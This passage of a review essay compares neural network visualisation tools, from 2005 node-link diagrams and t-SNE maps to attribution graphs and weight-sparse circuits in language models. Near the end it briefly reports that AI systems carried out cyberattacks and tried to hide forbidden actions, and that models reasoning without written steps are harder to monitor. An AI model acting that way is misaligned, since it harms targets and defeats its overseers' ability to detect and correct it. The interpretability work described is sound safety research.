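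To measure how well a map separated the classes, they looked at each dot's six nearest neighbours and calculated the share that belonged to the same class. The average over all the dots is the neighbourhood hit:

| Images | Network and layer | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Simpler network before training, last hidden layer | 84% |
| Handwritten digits | Simpler network after training, last hidden layer | 98% |
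| House numbers | Simpler network before training, last hidden layer | 21% |
| House numbers | Simpler network after training, first hidden layer | 53% |
| House numbers | Simpler network after training, last hidden layer | 67% |
| House numbers | Convolutional network after training, last hidden layer | 85% |

A convolutional network slides small windows of weights across the image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. The convolutional network classified 94% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 77% for the simpler network.

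The network in the first row still had random weights, but its map already showed fairly distinct clusters of digits. A map of the raw pixels had a neighbourhood hit of 89%, so the untrained network was mostly passing on structure already in the images. Clear clusters show that a network has learned something only if they are clearer than those from the raw data or from an untrained network.

The most useful discovery came from the house numbers, where each digit formed two clusters instead of one. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images that the dots represented and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. This difference has nothing to do with which digit is shown, so they guessed that removing it would make the task easier.

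They replaced every image with its gradient magnitude, which Tzeng and Ma had also supplied for each voxel. The gradient magnitude is large at the edge of a digit whether the digit is darker or lighter than its background. After retraining, the double clusters disappeared. The simpler network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, or 1,030 more test images classified correctly, and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points.

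The pattern led to a prediction that retraining confirmed, which is good evidence that the pattern was real. The contrast between digit and background may not have been the only reason for the improvement, since the new images also lacked colour and were slightly blurred. Other researchers already knew that adjusting the contrast sometimes helped with these images, but Rauber and colleagues knew of no earlier work that described the double clusters.

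The maps also helped identify individual errors, because a dot surrounded by dots of another class was often an image that the network had misclassified. These images were often hard for a person to read. On one map, the convolutional network misclassified only two of the 2,000 training images, and one of those was mislabeled.

A second kind of map has a dot for each node instead of each image. Rauber and colleagues placed two nodes close together if their activations rose and fell together, or if one consistently rose as the other fell. The nodes most useful for recognizing an 8 were scattered across the map before training but lay close together afterward. Using both maps for the house numbers, the researchers found that node 460 responded mainly to images of a 3 on a light background, which formed one of the two clusters for that digit.

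### Distorted distances

No flat map of this kind can be completely accurate. At most three points can all be the same distance apart on a page, and adding a fourth takes a third dimension. With 1,000 coordinates, as many as 1,001 points can be the same distance apart, so any drawing of them on a page has to make some look closer than others. Because t-SNE gives priority to near neighbours, a wide gap between two clusters is weak evidence that they are very different.

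Rauber and colleagues warn that starting t-SNE from different random positions may produce different outliers. They advise users to measure the quality of a map and discard any part that scores badly. They also consider clear clusters more informative than overlapping ones, because clear clusters mean that the classes are easy to separate, while an overlap may be created by the map itself. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) add in their survey, *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, that t-SNE's results are sensitive to its settings.

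The maps also don't show the names of the inputs. In Tzeng and Ma's diagrams, every line starts at a quantity such as brightness or position, but the horizontal and vertical directions on a t-SNE map have no meaning. Rauber and colleagues could interpret their clusters because anyone can see whether a digit is dark or light. On a map of the spam filter's hidden nodes, a user could read the emails in a cluster, but the map would not show which of the 82 words had put them in the same cluster.

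### Merging nodes and bundling connections

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the layout of nodes and lines but drew far fewer of both. They cite Tzeng and Ma as having taken a similar approach and criticize the earlier design for serious clutter when the network is large. Their program, CNNVis, simplifies a convolutional network as follows:

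1. It divides the layers into groups and shows one layer from each group. The user can expand a group to see the rest.
2. For each node, it calculates the average activation for every class of image. A network that recognizes ten kinds of object gives each node a list of ten averages.
3. It puts nodes with similar lists into the same cluster and draws the cluster as a rectangle. Inside, it shows the pieces of images that activate the nodes most, with larger pictures for more important nodes.
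4. For each pair of clusters in neighbouring layers, it averages the positive weights and the negative weights separately.
5. It looks for sets of clusters joined by similarly strong connections and draws each set as a bundle that passes through a small rectangle between the layers.

The fourth step avoids the cancellation that affects the connection-weight sum. If half the connections between two clusters have a weight of 3 and the other half −3, CNNVis draws a green curve for the 3 and a red one for the −3 instead of averaging them to 0. The fifth step reduces the number of lines. If three clusters each connect to the same four clusters in the next layer, drawing every connection takes 12 lines, but a bundle takes seven, with three into the rectangle and four out of it. The program hides the weaker connections unless the user asks for them.

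The clusters depend on what CNNVis averages. Suppose one node responds only to trucks seen from the front and another only to trucks seen from the side, and the training images contain equal numbers of both. The two nodes have the same average for trucks, so CNNVis would treat them as similar although they are never active for the same image. Users can correct a cluster by hand, and one expert moved a node that detected patches of colour out of a cluster that mostly detected stripes. He could do this only because the program displayed that node's pictures. Someone who sees only a few representatives of a cluster may not notice that another member doesn't belong.

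Liu and colleagues developed CNNVis over a year with six neural network experts, three of whom co-wrote the paper. They evaluated it in case studies with members of that group, using variants of a network that had 1.05 million weights and sorted small photographs into ten classes.

In one study, an expert compared networks of different depths and widths:

| Network | Error on test images | What the expert saw |
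|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 convolutional layers | 11.33% | Clusters in the top convolutional layer each matched one class |
| Shallower, 7 convolutional layers | 11.94% | More clusters that mixed trucks with cars |
| Deeper, 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% | Several layers in a row with almost entirely positive weights |
| Four times as wide | 12.33% | Many nodes in the lower layers that detected nearly the same thing |

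The positive weights matter because of this network's activation function, which returns 0 for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. If all the inputs and nearly all the weights are positive, the totals are positive too, and the function changes almost nothing. Several such layers in a row then do little more than compute a single weighted sum, so the expert concluded that some were redundant.

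The expert could already tell from the error rates which networks were worse, but said that CNNVis helped him find the layers to make narrower or remove. The study doesn't report that he removed any of them and tested the result, so his explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

In a second case, another expert had changed the network's output function and its measure of error, and training had stopped making progress. CNNVis showed that the weights were hardly changing and that most of them were negative. When he viewed the activations, he found clusters in which every node was at 0 for every class, with more of these clusters in the higher layers. Non-negative inputs multiplied by mostly negative weights give negative totals, which the activation function turns into 0. Back-propagation does not change the weights into a node that is always at 0, so training could not progress.

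To fix this, the expert added batch normalization, which rescales the totals before they reach the activation function. The new network trained successfully and had an error of 9.43%, lower than the original's. He had previously tried to find the problem by printing out numbers during training and had given up. Batch normalization often speeds up training anyway, so its success does not fully confirm the diagnosis. A simple count of inactive nodes in each layer might have revealed the same problem, but only to someone who thought of counting them.

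### Single cases and chosen subsets

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a program built for engineers at Facebook, whose data sets could contain billions of cases. The paper calls Tzeng and Ma's 2005 program one of the first visualization tools designed for neural networks, and credits it with drawing each neuron as a node and showing its activation for a given case. ActiVis dropped the connections between individual nodes but further developed the 2005 program's way of letting the user select the data.

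ActiVis first draws an overview of the network in which each symbol stands for a whole operation or set of values. When the user clicks on a set of values, such as the last hidden layer, the program opens a table of its activations. Each column is a node, each row is a case or a subset of cases, and a darker circle means a higher activation. A t-SNE map of the cases appears next to the table.

Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user whose network sorts questions into six categories. The network wrongly labels "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as a request for a description instead of a number. She suspects that the opening words caused the error, so she defines a subset containing every question with "What is" and adds it as a row. The subset's activations show no clear pattern, which suggests that the network has not learned to distinguish the different kinds of question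 that begin this way.

Tzeng and Ma's program summarized a whole selection in one diagram. ActiVis instead puts several subsets and single cases in the same table, so the user can compare a misclassified question with correctly classified ones.

ActiVis also calculates the summary more accurately. The 2005 program fed the mean of the selected inputs into the network, while ActiVis runs every case and then averages the activations. In the earlier example, a word appears 20 times in one email and never in the other nine, so its mean count is 2. If a hidden node receives only this count, with a weight of 3, the 2005 method gives an activation of f(6) = 0.998. The node's actual activation is 0.5 for nine of the emails and almost exactly 1 for the tenth, which averages 0.55. This average still hides the unusual email, but the user can add that email as a separate row.

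Running every case took about as long as testing the network. Kahng and colleagues tried the program on data sets with up to five million training cases. By default, the program lists only a sample of about 1,000 cases. Users can pick from these or add examples of their own.

More than 15 engineers and researchers at Facebook helped design ActiVis, and the company made it available on its internal platform. Three employees evaluated it in individual one-hour sessions, trying it on their own text classifiers and saying aloud what they were thinking. One noticed that some nodes were never active and that texts with very different content produced surprisingly similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but the paper does not report whether her network improved. The sessions show that people who build networks could use ActiVis and got ideas from it, but not whether the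 ideas were right or whether the same people would have done worse with an ordinary table of errors.

Another limitation is that ActiVis compares subsets its users define, so a problem that affects a subset nobody has thought of can go unnoticed. One engineer asked for the program to suggest interesting subsets, which Kahng and colleagues list as future work.

### Grouping by class

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) groups the classes instead of the nodes. Its program, Blocks, starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network mistakes one class for another. For a network that recognizes 1,000 classes of object, the table has a million cells, so each cell gets about one pixel in a large square on the screen.

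When Alsallakh and colleagues put similar classes next to each other, the errors formed two large blocks, one for natural things such as animals and plants and one for manufactured things such as vehicles. With the classes in an arbitrary order, the errors would look scattered. More than 98% of the errors fell inside the two blocks, so the networks rarely confused natural things with manufactured ones. Each block contained smaller ones, such as one for birds.

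They also found that a network's early layers could separate the large groups after only a few rounds of training, while the later layers needed many more rounds to separate individual classes. Using this finding, they designed a network that took the hierarchy into account, and reduced its top-5 error by more than a third. (The top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.)

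That is a stronger test than asking experts whether they like a program, because it measures the value of the discovery. But the classes came from WordNet, a database of English words that already arranges them in this hierarchy, so an engineer could have tried the same design without seeing the picture. Blocks also leaves out even more of the network than CNNVis does, because a confusion matrix shows which classes a network mixes up but not which nodes or connections are responsible.

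### The 2005 paper in later surveys

In their survey *Towards better analysis of machine learning models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) divide drawings of neural networks into point-based ones, such as Rauber and colleagues' maps, and network-based ones, which show how the nodes are connected. They call Tzeng and Ma's 2005 design a pioneer of the network-based kind and judge it effective for several dozen nodes. They present CNNVis as the solution for larger networks, but three of the survey's four authors also built CNNVis.

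The survey reproduces the 2005 drawings of two voxels and says they demonstrate why the network classified each one as it did. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because Tzeng and Ma did not test it by changing either voxel's inputs. The survey also attributes the first voxel's classification mainly to its position, although the original paper named both position and brightness.

Hohman and colleagues place the paper under node-link diagrams and describe the technique as one of the first proposed. Of the 38 works in their table of representative systems, the paper is the only one from before 2014. They find that such diagrams work well for smaller networks but turn into "hairballs" of crossing lines for large ones. The diagrams have been used successfully in teaching, as in TensorFlow Playground, a website where visitors build a very small network and watch it learn, which still draws every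 node and connection.

CNNVis and ActiVis cite Tzeng and Ma's 2005 paper, but Rauber and colleagues do not. The paper's influence is therefore clearest in programs that show individual nodes or let the user choose the data. Maps of activations are closer to Duch's pictures, which Tzeng and Ma criticized for leaving out the connections.

### Maps of features in language models

Merging nodes with similar activations works less well for language models, because a single node often responds to several unrelated things. Recent programs therefore start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of features. Most of the features are 0 for any given text, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single recognizable concept.

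Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, write the calculation as:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of the layer's activations, z is the list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from z. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the features in z at 0.

ConceptViz displays features from Gemma-2-2b, a small language model with 26 layers. In each layer, the autoencoder turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000 features to look through. The autoencoder's two tables of weights for a single layer have about 75 million entries, so its connections are also too numerous to draw.

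The program lets the user search for a concept instead. It first shows which layers have features that match the search, then displays one layer's features on a map with the relevant regions highlighted. When the user selects a feature, the program shows the texts that activate it most. The user can type new sentences to see whether they also activate the feature, or strengthen the feature while the model generates text to see whether the text changes as expected.

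That last check matters because the descriptions of the features can be wrong. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, wrote them from the texts that activated each feature most. Li and colleagues describe such explanations as quick but not robust. A feature described as "interest rates" might also respond to hobbies, and a user would discover this only by testing new sentences or deliberately changing the feature. Li and colleagues evaluated ConceptViz with two usage scenarios and a user study, and conclude that it makes features easier to find and check. The map does not show which features activate which others, but attribution graphs show this for one output at a time.

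Researchers disagree about whether to map all the features. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue against it because dots overlap in maps made with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and unrelated features can appear side by side. Their program shows only the features linked to a chosen list of concepts, and combines a projection with other drawings that preserve more of the relationships between the features.

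*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) argues the opposite, that ranking features or searching near known ones gives little help in finding rare features or whole families of related concepts. Its program, Concept Explorer, arranges features in a hierarchy so that the user can start with an overview and zoom in. It is designed to handle millions of features.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different mistakes. A full map may suggest a relationship that doesn't exist, while a short list of concepts can leave out the feature that matters. The omission seems worse for someone checking a model for unexpected behaviour, since they can test a suspicious pair of neighbours on the map but not a feature they never see.

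*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a program for language models that sort texts into classes, as a spam filter does. It narrows the choice of features by directing the user to those that correlate with the model's predictions or errors. For a spam filter, it might bring up a feature for urgent requests that is often active when the filter misclassifies ordinary email. The correlation would not prove that the feature caused those errors, because urgent emails may have other things in common. To find out, the user would have to suppress the feature and run the filter again.

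## How do the circuit diagrams drawn for language models compare with the 2005 diagrams?

Some researchers have gone back to drawing nodes and links to show how one feature leads to another. Such a drawing shows what *Zoom In*, a 2020 article, calls a circuit, which is a part of a network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Many of the article's circuits had fewer than a dozen features, and they were small enough to draw because they left out almost the entire network.

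The best-known recent version is the attribution graph, which shows how features inside a language model contributed to one word of its answer. Like Tzeng and Ma's diagrams, it depends on data the user selects, draws stronger links for more important connections and hides the weak ones. Its links are calculated more accurately, and researchers can test the graph by changing the model. But its nodes belong to an approximate copy of the model.

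### Weights multiplied across layers

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Hidden nodes had no names in earlier diagrams. To name them, Voss and colleagues drew each one as a feature visualization, an image that a program generates to activate the node strongly. One drawing shows the weights into a car detector, which responds to windows above wheels.

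To connect nodes that are two or more layers apart, they multiplied the weights of successive layers and ignored the activation functions or replaced them with straight lines. They called the results expanded weights. In a three-layer network, this is the same calculation as the connection-weight sum.

The expanded weights were sometimes easier to understand than the originals. For example, one node received its strongest connections from several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Multiplying the weights through to the previous layer showed that these detectors together detected an absence of colour in the centre of the image.

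Expanded weights failed for a node that detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture. This node responds whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, so an earlier node that detects fine texture excites it along some paths and inhibits it along others. The products of the weights along these paths cancel, so the earlier node appears to have almost no influence. The exclusive-or network's weights cancelled in the same way. One remedy that Voss and colleagues suggest is to calculate the gradient for a particular example, and attribution graphs use a similar idea.

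### Features in place of neurons

Modern language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token with hidden nodes, or neurons, much as a three-layer network does. Every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, which all later layers can use.

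A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a link between two neurons is hard to interpret. A common explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the neurons with features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as Texas. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the features. These features can replace the neurons because a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, rather than reconstructing a layer's activations as a sparse autoencoder does.

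Each feature takes its input from the running list at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the paths. For one analogy about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 links, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does use such a chain, the graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

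### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues make a graph for one prompt and one output token as follows:

1. They replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features. The result is the replacement model.
2. They add the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the features' prediction. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) at the values they have in the original model.
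3. They calculate the links between the tokens, the active features and the output.
4. They remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The corrections in the second step are necessary because the replacement model is a rough copy. On a test that left out easy tokens, the replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. With the corrections, the two models' outputs match exactly for the prompt being studied. The graph shows each correction as an error node with outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains the correction.

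The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is:

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature and wₛₜ is its effective weight on the target. The effective weight is the sum over all routes from the source to the target that don't pass through another feature, including routes through the fixed attention layers. The links entering a feature add up to its total input, which it passes on unchanged if it is above a threshold.

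The graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of links by a factor of 500, but hundreds of nodes can remain. Pruning also makes the explanation less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means that features and tokens account for all the important influences. Reducing the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and reducing it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58.

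Grouping makes the published diagrams simpler still. When the model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continued with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues drew the three features as one box. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so the boxes depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

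### The two-input network as an attribution graph

The same arithmetic works on the small network to which Garson's formula, as printed in 2005, gave two equal inputs. Input A has weights of 4 and 1 into the two hidden nodes, input B has weights of 1 and 4, and the hidden nodes have outgoing weights of 0.1 and 5. Replace the sigmoids with a function that passes positive totals on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, and set A to 1 and B to 0.2:

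| Link | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A to hidden node 1 | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| B to hidden node 1 | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| A to hidden node 2 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| B to hidden node 2 | 0.2 × 4 | 0.8 |
| Hidden node 1 to output | 4.2 × 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Hidden node 2 to output | 1.8 × 5 | 9 |

Through its two paths, A contributes 1 × (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 5) = 5.4, and B contributes 0.2 × (1 × 0.1 + 4 × 5) = 4.02, so the output is 9.42. A contributes more here, although B has the larger combined weight (20.1 against 5.4). With sigmoids, the contributions would not simply add up to the output, because a node's activation would no longer equal the sum of what it receives.

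An input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Here, setting A to 0 lowers the output by 5.4, the same as A's contribution, because both hidden nodes stay on. If the second node had a bias of −1, the output would be 4.42 and A's contribution would still be 5.4. But removing A would turn that node off, and the output would fall by only 4.40.

The pruning step uses a different score. It ignores the signs of the links, converts the links entering each node into shares that add up to 100%, and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. In this example, A scores 57% and B scores 43%. For a network with one hidden layer, this score is the version of Garson's formula that keeps the outgoing weights, with the activations included.

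It also has the same weakness as Garson's formula. In the earlier network, which computes A + 2B using weights of 5 and −4 from A, suppose A is 1 and B is 5. A contributes 1 to the output and B contributes 10, but their pruning scores are 49.5% and 50.5%. The effect is limited because the scores only decide what to hide. The links keep their signs, so a reader can still see when paths left in the graph cancel each other.

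### Comparison with the 2005 diagrams

| | 2005 diagrams | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Inputs, hidden nodes and output | Tokens, features, errors and output |
| Strength of a link | Product of two weights, or a share of such products | Source's activation times its effective weight |
| Nonlinear steps | Ignored in the printed formulas | Exact for the features that are active, with attention fixed |
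| Hidden from view | Links below a fixed threshold | Nodes and links with little influence on the output |
| Selected data | One data point or a set | One prompt and one output token |
| Check | Retraining without some inputs, removing hidden nodes | Changing features in the original model |

Using transcoder features as nodes has a drawback, because the features exist in the transcoder and the original model may do the same work differently. Tzeng and Ma could be wrong about how important a hidden node was, but the node was part of the network they drew.

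Attribution graphs keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total influence. If all 82 words in the spam filter had equal influence, about 65 would remain. This newer way of hiding links is better for large networks than a fixed threshold, which can hide nearly everything in them.

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a similar prompt may activate different features. It therefore lacks a useful ability of the 2005 diagrams, which could summarize a set of data.

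The checks also differ in which network they test. Tzeng and Ma tested new networks produced by retraining, whereas changing a feature inside the original language model tests the model that the graph is supposed to explain.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because the right answer is known and researchers can try every pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model correctly adds any two numbers below 100, so its response curves are straight lines, and researchers can't tell from them how it adds.

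The graph shows several parallel paths. One path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the answer at roughly 92. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup features are necessary for the same reason that exclusive-or needs hidden nodes. A feature adds up its inputs, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 combined must equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combined. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

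To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original values and ran the model again:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 91 |
| Number is about 30, or about 59 | Size path suppressed, last-digit path unaffected |
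| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

Both wrong answers stay in the nineties and only the last digit changes, which supports the graph's main claim that separate paths handle size and last digit. The graph does not explain which wrong digit appears. With the 6 suppressed, the model seems to add 9 to itself, which gives 18 and a last digit of 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91.

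Labelling the features was difficult even for addition. The researchers at first relied on examples of text alone, and took a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They noticed such mistakes by plotting each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums, but a feature about refusing harmful requests has no equivalent plot.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on questions that take more than one step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. It could have memorized the connection between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph showed both, with a direct path from Dallas to Austin and another through features for Texas.

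If the second path matters, changing the state should change the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Few kinds of damage would make the model name California's capital, so this is stronger evidence than suppressing features and seeing the answer get worse, which many kinds of damage could cause.

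Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes. Even those graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

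Attention causes many of the failures because the graph uses the original attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for text following "(B)". It left out the interesting part, how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When a request for malware was disguised with odd capital letters and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The diagrams also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts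 about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Features can be too specific as well. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" but found no feature that was active for all of them. Readers may therefore learn little about the other eleven prompts from a graph for one of them.

The interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. With attention fixed, changing a feature almost always has the predicted effect on the features directly linked to it, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Only effects further along the path and on the model's answer can prove the graph wrong. Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse a feature, sometimes at several times its original strength, because setting it to 0 changed too little. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

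Their broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72 out of a possible 1. In another test, they made the same small changes inside the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers, so long paths through a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

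### From one prompt to the whole network

A diagram of the transcoder's weights, drawn without a prompt, would describe the network in general. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of the strongest connections made no sense. For instance, a feature for naming games had large weights to features unrelated to games.

They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share the same running list of numbers, so nearly all of them have some weight on one another. A weight between features that are never active for the same text has no effect on the model's behaviour. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

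Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. In a graph for one prompt, an inactive feature has an activation of 0, so all its links are 0 too. Tzeng and Ma made a similar objection to drawings of weights alone, and also addressed it by selecting data.

Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of the interference, but it can also remove real connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the weighting removes an important connection. A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describes superposition as the main obstacle to reading a network's weights like a computer program.

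### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) criticize attribution graphs for relying on replacements that researchers only partly understand. A circuit may therefore reflect the replacement as well as the model. They instead train a model whose own wiring is simple enough to draw.

The weight-sparse language models were trained by setting all but the largest weights to 0 after each training step. In the sparsest of them, only about one weight in 1,000 is not 0. A line missing from the diagram of such a model means that there is no connection, whereas Tzeng and Ma's program hid weak connections that still affected the output.

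The models learned to write Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models of similar ability. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

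One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, and its complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention layer copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It calculates the average number of opening brackets per token and predicts two closing brackets, for a nested list, when that average is high. The diagram suggests two ways to fool the model. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. A very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close it only once. Both tricks worked, which is much more convincing evidence for the diagram than an explanation of known answers would be. The second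 worked on the complete model as well as on the circuit.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most advanced models. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day. As a partial solution, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's node that represents the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar experiment with another task had a weaker effect.

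### Open tools and attention

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs themselves, using a free library presented in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). According to its PyPI page, the library can calculate a graph, display it in a browser, and let users set features to new values to see how the output changes. With the last function, users can test a graph as soon as they have drawn it.

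The library needs a transcoder for the model being studied, which can take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model with two billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with nine billion.

Later work has begun to explain attention too. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The original attribution graphs could not have shown this mechanism because they treat attention as fixed.

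As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features. When a user selects an attention feature, the site lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another. The site also has a viewer for OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits.

### The laboratories' change of priorities

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain entire networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on practical safety problems.

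A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team developed attribution graphs. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully through their components and connections. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why.

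After these two changes, a complete diagram of a large model looks further away than it did in early 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues called a circuit that holds for every prompt the "North Star" of their research. Neither change means the published graphs were wrong.

### Resemblance without influence

The similarities to the 2005 diagrams probably arose independently. Voss and colleagues cite 11 works, the oldest from 2009 and none by Tzeng and Ma. Gao and colleagues cite research from as early as 1990 on removing weights, but none of the network-drawing programs of the 1990s or 2000s. Ameisen and colleagues say their work is most similar to two recent studies that also used transcoders to make graphs for single prompts.

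Researchers had found algorithms in neural networks' weights long before the circuits project. Wejchert and Tesauro's bond diagrams, for example, used the weights that came directly from a network's inputs to show how it recognized symmetric patterns. Voss and colleagues believed that nobody before the project had found meaningful algorithms in the weights between hidden layers, and they may be right.

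A weight's effect depends on the data and on the connections after it. Both groups faced this problem, so they arrived at similar designs.

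## Do people understand a network better after seeing such pictures?

An accurate diagram helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Tzeng and Ma published no user study in 2005, and many later studies did not check whether users' conclusions were right. Experiments with users measure three outcomes that people often confuse:

- Liking: users say that a picture is helpful, or prefer it to another one.
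- Felt understanding: users say that they understand the network.
- Performance: users predict what the network will do, or correct its mistakes, better than they would without the picture.

Researchers can most easily measure whether people like an explanation. In the study of *CafGa* (2025), a program for customizing the attribution scores of language models, experts chose the most helpful of three sets of scores. An expert might well choose the scores that match a person's reading of the text, even if the model relied on other words.

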